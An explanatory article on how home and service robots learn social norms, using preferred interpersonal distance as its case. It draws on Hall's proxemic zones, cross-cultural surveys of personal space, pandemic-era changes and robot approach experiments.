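# Whose social norms a home or service robot learns when people train it

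## Where a robot's idea of the right distance comes from

Home and service robots fetch, carry, clean and keep people company in places where people live, work or pass through. Many can change their behaviour after delivery through interactive training, in which people show them what to do, correct them, rate them or make requests. Few people teach a robot but many have to live around it, which raises the question of whose habits it learns. The distance a robot keeps from people is a good test of that question. Researchers can measure distance in centimetres, and they have compared it across cultures for some sixty years in proxemics, the study of how people use the space between them.

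Suppose an owner in Naples, who is a little deaf, teaches her robot to stop 50 cm from her chair when it brings tea, so that she can hear it and reach the cup. After a few weeks it does so every time. When a friend of her son's visits from Boston, the robot brings him tea, stops at 50 cm, and he pushes his chair back. The owner trained the robot well for herself, but it stored only the distance and not her reasons for choosing it, and whether 50 cm suits anyone else depends on those reasons.

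### Norms, preferences and conventions

Perhaps the owner taught 50 cm because people in Naples stand that close. If so, she passed on a social norm, a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists how close to stand to someone while talking and which side of the road to drive on as norms. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and to think it ought to be followed.

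Or perhaps she taught the robot 50 cm because of her hearing. That would be a personal preference, something one person likes whether or not others share or expect it. In *Proxemics 101*, Kreuz and Roberts raise the possibility that conversational distance is only a personal preference, and give the "close talker" from the sitcom *Seinfeld* as an example.

Which side to pass on is a coordination convention, a norm that works because everyone nearby makes the same choice. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates the game that the philosopher David Lewis used to analyse such conventions. Two players each choose A or B, and each gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Two people meeting in a corridor play roughly this game. They pass each other if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but end up face to face if one keeps right and the other keeps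 left.

This difference determines how much one trainer can teach a robot about other people. One local person is nearly enough to teach it which side to pass on, and it should probably ignore an owner who prefers the other side. Distance can vary more from person to person, since a robot can stop at 50 cm for one and 120 cm for another without causing a collision. Two people in conversation have less freedom because they share a single gap, and one of them may have to tolerate a distance they dislike. In *A System for the Notation of Proxemic Behavior*, the anthropologist Edward T. Hall (1963) describes a colleague who had worked with the French for twelve years, still could not stand how close they came, and barricaded himself behind his desk. A robot feels no such discomfort, so only the person's comfort needs to count.

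That makes it easy for a robot to respect a personal preference, but the robot may still mistake the preference for a social norm. If the owner prefers 50 cm because of a norm, that distance is a reasonable guess for her neighbours but a poor one for the guest. If she prefers it because of her hearing, it is a poor guess for the neighbours too. The robot cannot distinguish these cases from her feedback alone and would need feedback from a second person.

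### Hall's zones and where they came from

Robot researchers often start from the distances in *The Hidden Dimension* (Hall, 1966). In it, Hall coined the word proxemics and sorted the distances between people into four zones, each with a close and a far phase. He began by talking to the linguist George Trager from different distances, and the two measured the gap whenever they agreed that the voice had shifted. This gave eight distances, which Hall later cut to four. He published them in feet and inches, and they are converted to centimetres below.

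| Zone | Close phase | Far phase | What Hall placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | contact to 15 cm | 15–46 cm | love-making, comforting, whispering |
| Personal | 46–76 cm | 76–122 cm | husband and wife; talk at arm's length |
| Social | 122–213 cm | 213–366 cm | colleagues at work; formal business |
| Public | 366–762 cm | beyond 762 cm | speakers and important public figures |

Later papers disagree about where the social zone ends. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 42 countries, puts the end at 210 cm, while some writing on robots puts it at 350 cm. Hall's own boundary is 12 feet, or 366 cm. The 210 cm figure is where the close phase of his social zone ends, at 7 feet, and 350 cm looks like a loose rounding of the full 12 feet. Hall put the visitor's chair in an ordinary office eight or nine feet, about 2.5 m, from the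 person behind the desk, so a designer who used the 210 cm limit would place that visitor outside the social zone, at a distance meant for audiences.

A bigger problem is whom Hall studied. He observed and interviewed healthy middle-class adults, mostly natives of the northeastern seaboard of the United States, many of them in business and the professions. He called the zones a first approximation and warned that they did not represent human behaviour in general, or even American behaviour. In *Silent Assumptions in Social Communication*, he likewise offered the four distances for "the American non-contact group" and only possibly for others. The Boston guest resembles the people Hall studied, and the robot stood 50 cm away, a distance at which they accepted a spouse.

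People also stand closer together when it is noisy or dimly lit. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Proxemics*, strangers who have to stand close in a lift compensate by avoiding facing each other or making eye contact. A robot at an acceptable distance might therefore still bother someone by pointing its camera at their face.

Hall's other legacy is the division of cultures into contact and noncontact. He used "noncontact" for people who put many restrictions on touching strangers and casual acquaintances. In the American case, these were mostly people of north European origin. The same distance could seem close to an American and far to an Arab. *The Hidden Dimension* describes an elderly Arab diplomat in an American hospital who took the nurses' professional distance for neglect. Hall thought any distance from 122 to 213 cm was ambiguous to Arabs and likely to offend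 them. So a robot can also serve a guest badly by staying too far away. But Hall also wrote that Arabs don't hold all their conversations at close range, and may talk across the width of a room on social occasions.

In the later version of this division that Sorokowska and colleagues describe, southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries are contact cultures, and North America, northern Europe and Asia are noncontact cultures. The evidence for this grouping is a weak basis for setting a robot's stopping distance by region. Sorokowska and colleagues note that much of the support was anecdotal, many early studies tested foreign students in the United States, results for Asia conflicted, and nobody had examined African countries. Hall's own remarks on Japan also fit the grouping badly, since he said the Japanese tolerated crowding in public far more than Americans or northern Europeans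 did. Within Europe, *Interpersonal distance, body orientation, and touch* found partial support for the division, but that support concerned touch, with Italian and Greek pairs touching more than English, French and Dutch pairs.

### Four ways a distance gets into a robot

The plainest way is for the designer to write it in, either as a fixed number or as part of a cost function. A cost function is a formula that gives each possible action a number for how bad it is, and the robot takes the action with the lowest number. Suppose someone is standing in a corridor and the robot has two ways past. The direct path is 5.0 m long and comes within 40 cm of the person. The wider path is 5.6 m long and comes within 100 cm. A very simple cost function would be

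cost = path length + *w* × intrusion

where intrusion is how far, in metres, the path cuts inside a circle of radius 1.2 m around the person, and *w* is a weight. The direct path then costs 5.0 + 0.8*w* and the wider one 5.6 + 0.2*w*. They tie at *w* = 1. Below that the robot brushes past, and above it the robot goes round. A designer who sets *w* = 2 has decided that a metre of intrusion is as bad as two metres of extra driving, and has decided it for everyone who will ever stand in that corridor. The 1.2 m is a judgement too. In this example it is the edge of Hall's personal zone, rounded.

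A reward function is the same device with the sign reversed, so high numbers are good. It is central to reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and receives a reward or a penalty for them. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) surveys its use in robots that interact with people. The learning program looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that yields the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total has the form *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …, with *γ* between 0 and 1. The reward may come from a designer's formula or from a person pressing a button. Either way, the program optimizes only for what the reward measures. If the reward measures only the owner's comfort, a guest's discomfort does not lower the robot's total.

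Designers can also record people instead of specifying the distance themselves. They film pedestrians, or have someone steer the robot through a crowd, and a learning program either copies the behaviour or infers a cost function that the behaviour minimises. The distance then depends on the judgement of the people in the recording, who may only have been walking to work, and of whoever chose where to put the camera.

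Raters judge distance more deliberately. A company or laboratory shows people pictures or clips of a robot near somebody and asks them to score what they see, and a model learns to predict the scores. The people who recruit the raters and combine their scores also influence what the robot learns. If half the raters want 40 cm and the other half want 120 cm, the average is 80 cm, which may suit none of them.

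The trainer's feedback comes last, after delivery, and can change the robot's behaviour only within limits the designer has set. If the software prevents the robot from stopping nearer than 45 cm, the trainer cannot teach it to stop at 30. The designer's numbers, the recordings and the ratings together produce the default, which is how the robot behaves towards someone it has learned nothing about. The trainer then changes the default, either for everyone or for one identified person, which is personalisation. Akalin and Loutfi list the ability to learn a separate policy for each user among the main advantages of reinforcement learning. In the Naples flat, a shared policy gives the guest the owner's 50 cm, while separate policies give him the default, in which case his distance depends on who made it.

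### How people train a robot

In a demonstration, the trainer steers the robot by remote control to the spot she wants, or takes hold of it and walks it there. She does not need to know the distance in centimetres. But a demonstration also includes incidental details of the scene, and the learning program has to infer which details mattered. If a table leg blocked the way at 40 cm, the trainer's decision to stop the robot at 50 cm may have had nothing to do with comfort.

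A trainer corrects something the robot has already done, for example by pushing it back 20 cm or telling it not to come so close. Both corrections show the robot which way to move, but only the push shows how far. People correct a robot when they mind enough to bother, so a robot that nobody corrects may be at the right distance or at one people just tolerate.

Teaching by reward or rating requires less of the trainer, who only has to press a button, pat the robot, praise it or score it out of five. The trainer judges the last action, and the program looks for a better one, partly by experiment. Under one common rule, the robot picks a random action with a small probability and otherwise takes the best action it has found so far, so someone has to put up with it standing too close or too far away while it learns. Akalin and Loutfi report that human trainers reward more than they punish and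 give less feedback as they get bored or tired. They also cite an experiment in which experts could teach a robot its task in the time allowed and inexperienced users could not. In a household, that difference would favour whoever is best with gadgets.

A trainer can compare two behaviours without having to give a number. The robot approaches once to 80 cm and once to 160 cm, and she says which she preferred. If she has one best distance and her liking drops equally in both directions from it, each answer halves the remaining range, so five consistent answers narrow a 160 cm range to 5 cm. But the program picks the pairs, so she can only choose distances it offers.

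A trainer who states a preference aloud can attach conditions ("keep back while I'm cooking") and can speak for others, for example by asking the robot to give her mother more room. Software still has to turn the words into centimetres. It is also unclear how well people can describe the distance they want. Hall held that people are largely unaware of their habits of distance, and that asking them directly would reveal little of what matters.

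The last form needs no effort from the person, because the robot treats a facial expression or a step back as feedback. Faces are a poor source of feedback. In *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Gunes and Churamani (2023) took models trained on public collections of faces and tested them on people doing work-like tasks. The models labelled concentration as surprise or negative feeling. Such models are also less accurate for children and the elderly than for young and middle-aged adults, which is a serious fault in a home robot. People misread faces across cultures as well. One of Hall's Arab informants nearly got into fights with American men because of how he looked at them, though he meant no offence. A step back is easier to read, and the robot can measure it, but people also step back for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as letting someone through or reaching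 a shelf.

### Who gives the feedback

The designer sets the default distance, the limits and the list of signals that count as feedback before the robot is in daily use, and gives no feedback after that. Raters also give their feedback beforehand, usually about a robot they will never use. Only the trainer, normally the owner or main user, gives feedback day after day. Another member of the household who finds the robot too close can push it away, but the robot will learn from this only if its software accepts corrections from people other than the registered user.

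The remaining group is bystanders, such as guests, visiting nurses and people on the pavement, who share the space but neither chose nor trained the robot. *Walking with Robots* (2026) calls people who encounter robots without using them "incidentally copresent persons", and some papers use "existence acceptance" for their willingness to have the robot around at all. Bystanders seldom produce anything a learning program could use. In the field study *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), most passers-by walked past the robot for much of the deployment without noticing it, and most of those who did notice stared and kept walking. In *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025), bystanders at a museum exhibition explained the robot's behaviour to the person talking to it, but they did so in side conversations that excluded the robot, and they often referred to it as "it" or "he".

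Akalin and Loutfi adopt a definition from earlier work in which a social robot follows the norms expected by "the people with whom the robot is intended to interact". The owner in Naples is plainly one of these people, but her guest may not be.

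## Surveys of personal space in different countries

A designer who wants a separate default for each country needs to know how far apart people there like to stand. In 2013 Sorokowska and colleagues gave the same paper task to 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. Each sheet showed two human-like figures, A and B, at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. People imagined they were A and marked where B should stop for them to feel comfortable in a conversation. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and a person close to them. The team chose a drawing because it needed little translation. Local researchers sought ordinary residents rather than students, and recruited them through advertisements, personal contacts and visits to shopping centres.

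### The country averages

The main article gives the country averages as a chart. Gokmen, Turen and colleagues measured the chart with an image editor to get numbers for *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19* (2020). Journalists seem to have read it by eye, and their figures differ. The Irish radio station Newstalk gives 140 cm as the distance Romanians want from strangers, while The Independent's *How personal space boundaries vary in different countries* gives 130 cm. Figures of 137 cm for Romania and 76 cm for Argentina also circulate. These equal 4.5 and 2.5 feet, so they are probably 140 and 80 cm rounded to the nearest half foot and converted back.

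The highest and lowest figures in the table come from Newstalk. The English figure comes from *You’re in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world* (Jarrett, 2017). The American figure, converted from 35 inches, comes from MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). Only the Croatian average is exact. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* (Hromatko, Grus and Kolđeraj, 2021) includes it for comparison with its own data.

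| Country | People asked | Where a stranger should stop | Place in Hall's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 56 | 140 cm | unclear |
| Hungary | 237 | 130 cm | unclear |
| Saudi Arabia | 198 | 127 cm | contact |
| Croatia | 614 | 109 cm | unclear |
| England | 100 | about 100 cm | noncontact |
| United States | 424 | about 89 cm | noncontact |
| Bulgaria | 102 | 81 cm | unclear |
| Argentina | 201 | 80 cm | contact |

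In *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*, Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021) reused the 2013 answers from 22 countries and found that most European averages were under a metre, even for strangers. Those distances fall within Hall's personal zone, which he associated with people who know each other.

The overall averages in the original article should be used with caution as a worldwide default. Sorokowska and colleagues give them as 135.1 cm for a stranger, 91.7 cm for an acquaintance and 31.9 cm for a close person. The first and last cannot be averages of the answers, because only Romania is above 135 cm for strangers and the lowest national figure for a close person, Norway's, is about 40 cm. All three match the intercepts of the team's regression models, which are the values the models give when every predictor is zero. Here that seems to mean a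 newborn in a country with an average temperature of 0 °C and a score of zero on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, schooling and income that runs from 0 to 1.

With more typical values, such as a 40-year-old in a country at 14 °C with an index of 0.78, those three terms lower the stranger's distance to about 98 cm and raise the close person's to about 53 cm. A robot that used the printed averages as its default would stop nearly 40 cm too far from strangers and about 20 cm too near to the people most familiar to it.

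### Age, gender and temperature

In the same models, for each extra degree of average yearly temperature, people let strangers come 0.82 cm closer but wanted close persons 1.27 cm farther away. For a place 15 degrees warmer than another, that makes strangers about 12 cm closer and close persons about 19 cm farther away. Sorokowska and colleagues suggest that people in cold places may stand near their intimates for warmth, or that people in hot places may keep their distance because infections are more common there, but their data cannot show which explanation is right.

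Women wanted 3.7 cm more distance from strangers than men did and 2.7 cm more from acquaintances, with no difference for close persons. Most earlier studies had found that women stand closer than men. The task did not specify the other person's sex, so men and women may have pictured different people. The gap also varied by country, and for strangers it was especially large in countries including Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. Older people wanted slightly more distance from acquaintances and close persons, but the increase was 0.08 cm a year, or 4 cm over fifty years. Adjusting a robot's default distance for a user's age and sex would therefore change it by a few centimetres.

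None of the other national measures (the development index, population growth, favouritism towards one's own group and two measures of parasites) reliably predicted distance, but 42 countries is a small sample for testing so many predictors at once. For strangers, the estimate for the development index was −34 cm, with a standard error of 32 cm. Moving from the bottom of the index to the top might therefore reduce the distance by almost a metre or increase it by about 30 cm. The survey doesn't establish whether people in richer countries stand closer.

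### How much people in one country differ

Croatia has the largest sample, and Hromatko and colleagues also give its standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically fall from the average. For strangers, the average was 108.9 cm and the standard deviation was 28.7 cm. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of Croatians chose a distance between 80 and 138 cm. Those limits are almost exactly the averages of Argentina and Romania, the lowest and highest in the ranking. About one Croatian in six wanted less room than the average Argentine, and one in seven wanted more than the average Romanian.

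These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation comes from differences between countries. The estimate assumes that the spread within every country is like Croatia's and that the 42 national averages lie between 80 and 140 cm. Differences between countries then account for about a fifth of the total variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean) if most of the averages cluster in the middle of that range, or about a quarter if they are spread evenly across it. The rest comes from differences between people in the same country.

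The overlap can also be put as a bet on two people. Take one person at random from each of two countries whose averages differ by *d*. If answers in both follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the chance that the person from the country with the larger average wants more room is

Φ(*d* / (*s*√2))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With *s* at 28.7 cm, a Romanian wants more room than an Argentine 93% of the time. For countries 20 cm apart the figure is 69%, and at 8 cm it is 58%, not much better than tossing a coin.

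The travel publisher Lonely Planet ranks Italy tenth closest for distance from strangers, and MinnPost ranks the United States thirteenth. Italy's average must then lie between third-placed Bulgaria's 81 cm and the American 89 cm, so the two countries differ by at most 8 cm. The guest from Boston pushed his chair back from the robot in Naples at 50 cm, but a guest from Milan might well have done the same. No country in the survey had an average close to 50 cm for strangers. According to Jarrett, Romanians chose about that distance for people they were close to. If the owner taught the robot a norm at all, it was probably one for family and close friends, which the robot then applied to a visitor.

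Part of the spread within a country is noise, because each person made only one mark for each relationship and might have put it elsewhere the next day. Other differences have lasting causes. *People with a history of childhood maltreatment prefer larger social distances* (Dolan, 2024) reports on an international study of adults from dozens of countries. Those who had suffered childhood maltreatment wanted more distance from other people, as did those with insecure attachment or little social support. A robot cannot observe such a history, and guests should not have to explain theirs, so the robot could let them set the distance themselves.

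Where people live within a country can matter too. In April and May 2020, Hromatko and colleagues surveyed 412 Croatians on the mainland and 356 on islands, and the two groups wanted different distances from strangers. The survey of 42 countries had only 53 sites, so at least 31 countries had just one. Romania's record figure comes from 56 people, 48 of them women. Chance alone gives an average from so few people a margin of error of about 8 cm either way, and how the researchers recruited them could add more error. The high share of women explains little of the figure, because the gender difference is so small.

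### Hall's division against the rankings

Lonely Planet lists the ten countries at each end of the ranking of personal distance from strangers. Argentina, Peru, Greece and Italy are among the ten with the smallest distances, and Pakistan, Estonia, Hong Kong and China are among the ten with the largest. These placements fit Hall's division into contact and noncontact cultures.

Saudi Arabia does not fit the division, because it has the third-largest distance for strangers in the survey. Quartz's *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person* notes that Saudis also stand farther from people they are close to than Argentines stand from strangers. Colombia is among the ten countries with the largest distances, while Argentina and Peru have the smallest, so the region is a poor guide to any one Latin American country. Austria is among the ten with the smallest distances,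 which counts against the division if Austria belongs to northern Europe. Creighton and colleagues found that people in Portugal, like those in Norway, Germany and Great Britain, keep strangers about a metre away or more, which puts all four countries in the middle of the ranking.

Most of the eleven countries on Lonely Planet's lists that the division clearly covers, or about twelve if southern Europe is defined broadly, fall on the expected side. But the division makes no clear prediction for Romania, Hungary, Turkey, Uganda, Ukraine, Slovakia or Russia, which are all at one end or the other. A designer who set a robot's distance by region would do somewhat better than chance but would get Saudi Arabia badly wrong. For a Saudi stranger, the designer would probably choose a distance near Argentina's 80 cm, which is 47 cm less than the average Saudi answer.

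Older studies supported Hall more strongly. According to Gokmen and colleagues, a 1968 study found that Greeks and Italians wanted less space than Swedes, Scots and Americans, and a 1970 study found the difference Hall expected among foreign students in the United States. These studies compared a few groups chosen from each side of Hall's division, and mostly did not include the countries that now seem not to fit it.

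In a newer comparison, *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues (2026) tested 305 students in Madrid, Trento and Nagasaki. Each student watched six figures approach one at a time on a laptop (a robot, a boy, a girl, a man, a woman and an elderly woman) and pressed the space bar when the figure was too close. The Spaniards stopped the figures at an average distance of 8.4 screen units out of a possible 10.4, the Italians at 7.7 and the Japanese at 7.3. Contrary to the prediction, the Japanese, who are classed as noncontact, let the figures come nearest.

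The groups overlapped here as well. By the same calculation, using Iandolo and colleagues' standard deviations, a Spanish student would stop the figures earlier than a Japanese student about 72% of the time, and an Italian student would do so about 57% of the time. The averages combine the robot with the five people, so they do not give a distance for robots alone. Iandolo and colleagues also warn that norms of closeness may not carry over from a screen to a room. That could explain why the Japanese result conflicts with Hall, since a figure on a laptop cannot touch anyone. The experiment is therefore evidence against using the division for robots on screens, but only weak evidence against using it for robots in hallways.

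Two groups can also have the same average distance and still follow different rules. *Perceived Interpersonal Distances*, published in 2023, compared 100 young Taiwanese with 100 young Southeast Asians and found no overall difference, but gender affected distance differently in the two groups. A robot that used one distance for both groups would be right on average but would miss the effect of gender in each.

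### What happened in the pandemic

The answers from 42 countries are now more than a decade old. Croy, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *COVID-19 and Social Distancing*, analysed nearly 14,000 cases from two later cross-cultural surveys. The first survey took place two years before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the second in May and June 2021, when infection rates were down and fairly stable. People in the second survey preferred distances that were 54% larger. The increase occurred in every country and every type of relationship, and it was greater among people who considered themselves vulnerable to disease.

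In 2013, the average Romanian wanted 75% more room from a stranger than the average Argentine, the widest gap between countries. Within a few years, people's answers shifted by nearly as much, 54%. An increase of that size would raise Argentina's 80 cm to 123 cm, close to the Saudi figure from 2013.

Their behaviour may not have shifted in the same way, since people in the second survey also reported more touching than people in the first. Croy and colleagues discuss this in terms of two motives that could conflict, protecting oneself and being kind to others. After a year of official advice to keep apart, people may also have marked the distance they thought proper but kept hugging their relatives. In that case, the survey measured a social norm more than personal preferences, and a robot that used the new distances at home might stand farther away than the family wanted.

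It is less clear whether the rise lasted. Welsch, Wessels and colleagues (2021), in *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis*, questioned 136 Germans over five weeks in spring 2020 and again in August and October. Participants' preferred distance rose in the first wave and then varied with the number of infections in Germany, which suggests that much of the rise could reverse. But Croy and colleagues found their 54% during a calm period, so the rise did not simply disappear when cases fell. The German participants expected to keep some of the extra distance even with no risk of infection, but people are not very good at predicting their own habits, and neither study followed anyone beyond 2021.

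Even a temporary change in preferred distance is a problem for a robot that stores what it learns. A robot delivered in 2021 with a default based on the 2013 averages would have stood closer than its users said they wanted. A robot could also stand too far away if its owner taught it to keep well back in 2021 and has since returned to her old habits. She can retrain it when she notices, but if it applies her old corrections to everyone, it will also keep its pandemic distance from guests, who can't retrain it. A robot could avoid some of these errors by recording when it learned each distance and giving older feedback less weight.

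### From a drawing to a robot

Participants in the 42-country survey reported the distances they would prefer in an imagined conversation. Sorokowska and colleagues accept that these preferences may differ from the distances people actually choose, and Hall doubted that people could report their own distances at all. Participants also had to convert a feeling into centimetres on a paper scale, and mistakes in doing so would shift the averages even if people stood no differently. The country rankings are probably more reliable than the distances themselves, provided people everywhere misread the scale in a similar way.

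A home robot also does more than talk with people. It passes them in doorways, comes up behind them and reaches past them to put down a cup. Survey participants did not mark distances for these situations, and the drawing did not show B's height or speed.

It is harder to decide which of the three answers applies to a robot: the distance for a stranger, an acquaintance or a close person. Countries that wanted more distance from strangers usually wanted more from acquaintances too, with a correlation of 0.69 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation between strangers and close persons was only 0.38, so a country's distance for one is a poor guide to its distance for the other. Norwegians were near the middle for strangers but wanted the shortest distance of all from close persons. Romanians wanted 140 cm from a stranger and about 50 cm from someone close, a difference of about 90 cm, while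 the stranger averages of all 42 countries span only 60 cm. The right distance for a robot in Romania would therefore depend more on whether people treated it as a stranger or as one of the family than on which country's stranger average the designer had used.

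## Experiments on how close a robot may come

To find out whether people treat a robot like a stranger or a family member, researchers usually use the stop procedure. The robot starts a few metres away and drives straight towards a person, who says "stop" or presses a button when it has come as near as they want. The remaining gap is the comfort distance.

In *The Influence of Subjects' Personality Traits on Personal Spatial Zones* (2005), Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues ran the procedure with 28 staff and students of the University of Hertfordshire, in a conference room furnished as a sitting room. Two hidden operators steered the robot, a PeopleBot, which is a wheeled machine 1.1 m tall with a camera and a lifting arm. The same people also walked up to the robot and stopped where they felt comfortable. About 40% of them came closer than 45 cm, which in Hall's scheme is the zone reserved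 for lovers and close friends. Another 39% stopped in the personal zone and 21% in the social zone.

Walters and colleagues suggest that the 40% did not see the PeopleBot as a social being, in which case they had no reason to keep a polite distance. They were probably not treating it as a close friend. In the paper survey of 42 countries, the English wanted about 100 cm between themselves and a stranger. A designer who used that figure in Hertfordshire would have kept the robot more than twice as far away as many of these participants chose to stand.

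*Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a direct comparison. Either a person or a robot came too close to participants, who did more to compensate for the intrusion when the intruder was a person, for example by stepping back, leaning away or avoiding eye contact. The finding needs some caution because the team's first, simpler analysis led to a different conclusion, which they now call premature.

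### What the stop procedure measures

Details of the procedure can change the measured distance by more than most pairs of countries differ. The Hertfordshire robot drove at about 1 m/s. At that speed, a person who takes 0.3 seconds to speak up lets the robot come 30 cm closer than they intended. At 0.4 m/s, it would come only 12 cm closer. Walters and colleagues used video to estimate the robot's distance when the person spoke, to the nearest 25 cm, because the robot usually travelled at least another half metre before the operators could stop it. Its safety system also kept it at least 50 cm from everyone, and 38% of participants let it come right up to that limit, so their comfort distance is known only to be 50 cm or less.

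Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027), in *CALM*, used a slower robot and a different measurement. Each of their 41 participants, from a university community, sat on a chair while a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked towards them at 0.4 m/s from 3.5 m away. Participants pressed a mouse button to stop the robot, and the team then measured the distance from its centre to the centre of the chair. A distance of 60 cm measured this way leaves much less than 60 cm of free space, because the robot's body and the person's knees take up some of it. A designer who copies a comfort distance from a paper therefore needs to know which points it was measured between.

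The procedure also finds the nearest distance a person will accept, which may not be the one they prefer. A robot that always stopped there would be close to bothering people. The two distances may be close, though. Walters and colleagues asked people to walk up to a robot as far as they felt comfortable, then to go as close as they physically could, and then to back off to their most comfortable distance. Almost everyone backed off to within 25 cm of where they had first stopped.

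*Come Closer* (2023) avoided the problem of reaction time by recording where people chose to stand in front of a stationary robot receptionist. The distances ranged from 23 cm to 208 cm, and from 41 cm to 147 cm among people who talked to the robot. This is close to everyday behaviour, but people also choose where to stand for reasons such as hearing the robot better.

In a fixed-distance experiment, people rate distances the researcher chose. Participants in *SensHRPS* (2025) talked with a robot for three minutes at 2.0 m, then at 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m, and filled in a questionnaire after each talk. A three-minute conversation resembles home use more than a single approach does. But everyone went from far to near, so they had already talked with the robot for nine minutes before the 0.5 m conversation. If people relax as they get used to a robot, the closest distance will seem more acceptable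 to them than it would to someone who had just met the robot.

Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) combined published distances in *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, a literature review and meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results from many experiments). They had to get some of the information by email or estimate it from the text and figures of the original papers. When a paper leaves out such basic numbers, other teams cannot easily repeat the experiment or check their own results against it. Pooling also cannot correct for differences in method. Averaging the free space at the moment someone spoke with the centre-to-centre distance after braking would not give a distance that any robot should keep. Comparisons within one experiment are more useful because the method stays the same and only one thing changes.

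### Experience, attitudes and personality

Some of the differences come from what people are used to. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, tested 30 people and found that those who had experience with robots or had owned pets needed less space around a robot. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022), in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, tested 72 people and also found that comfort distances shrank with experience. Walters and colleagues found no clear effect of robotics experience, but with 28 people they could easily have missed a moderate one.

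If people do let a robot come closer as they get used to it, an owner who has lived with one for some months would teach it a distance that suits someone with similar experience. A neighbour who has never met a robot would want more room, even though the two of them follow the same norms.

Attitudes towards robots probably have a similar effect. Takayama and Pantofaru found that people kept an approaching robot farther away if they had negative attitudes towards robots or scored high on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and get upset. People who buy a home robot presumably dislike robots less than average, so the distance they find comfortable is likely to be too short for some of their guests.

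The findings on other personality traits conflict. Agreeable people stood closer to the robot in Takayama and Pantofaru's experiment. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space* (2020), agreeable people and conscientious people both kept farther away. Walters and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as creative, impulsive and active stayed farther from the robot, and they called this group of traits "proactiveness". *A personalized robot companion*, another experiment from Hertfordshire, with 33 people, suggested that distance was linked to extraversion and conscientiousness.

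Some of these links may be real for one robot and absent for another, and others are probably due to chance. A team that tests ten unrelated traits against the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of finding at least one link that does not exist. Walters and colleagues hoped that a robot could one day set its distance from its user's personality profile. Twenty years later, findings still conflict on whether friendly people want more room or less, so a personality questionnaire would be a poor way to set a robot's distance.

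### Gaze and direction

How much a robot bothers someone at a given distance can depend on where it looks. Takayama and Pantofaru turned their robot's head towards participants' faces or legs. When it looked at their faces, women wanted more distance and men wanted less. An average over both sexes would partly hide this effect, and a robot adjusted to suit a male owner could become worse for his wife. The experiment needs repeating because it had only 30 participants, which left two small groups when they were split by sex.

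How much people like a robot may affect the distance they keep from it as much as their sex does. *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots* (Eresha, Häring and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which Mumm and Mutlu varied a robot's gaze and likeability for 60 people. Those who disliked the robot moved farther away when it looked at them more, but those who liked it did not.

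The amount of space a person finds comfortable varies with direction. *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* (2025) found that people wanted more distance from a robot approaching from the front than from behind, whether they were sitting or standing. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* seems at first to contradict this, because people in those experiments were less comfortable when a robot passed behind them than in front, especially if it was humanoid.

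However, the tasks were different. A robot coming from the front is heading for the person and may be about to interact with them, while one passing in front is in plain view and going elsewhere. People may also stop a robot behind them late because they cannot see how near it is, so a short distance at the back may not mean they are comfortable. A robot that learned only from stops could then learn to come too close to people from behind.

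### The robot's size, speed and arms

It is unclear whether people want more distance from a tall robot. Joosse and colleagues review an experiment in which a robot of up to 170 cm made people more uncomfortable than one of 35 cm. The taller robot also had a humanoid body, so height may not have caused the discomfort. In a later experiment, participants had no overall preference between robots of 120 and 140 cm. Speed has a clearer effect. In one experiment that Joosse and colleagues review, people preferred speeds of 0.25 and 0.4 m/s to 1 m/s, the speed at which the Hertfordshire robot approached its participants.

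A robot's posture also affects how close people let it come, and a single robot can change its posture from one minute to the next. Gao and colleagues had their humanoid approach people with its arms in one of four positions, in a room 2.5 m wide and in one 5 m wide. The "80% boundary" in the table below is the distance within which 80% of the stops fell, across both rooms. About one person in five would stop the robot before it got that close.

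| Arms | Reach in front of the body | Average stop, narrow room | Average stop, wide room | 80% boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| Partly extended | 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

People stopped the robot 31 to 36 cm farther away when its arms were straight out than when they were down. But its outstretched hands reached 45 cm farther forward, so the gap between the person and the nearest part of the robot shrank by 9 to 14 cm. Gao and colleagues cannot tell whether participants were watching the hands, the body or the whole figure.

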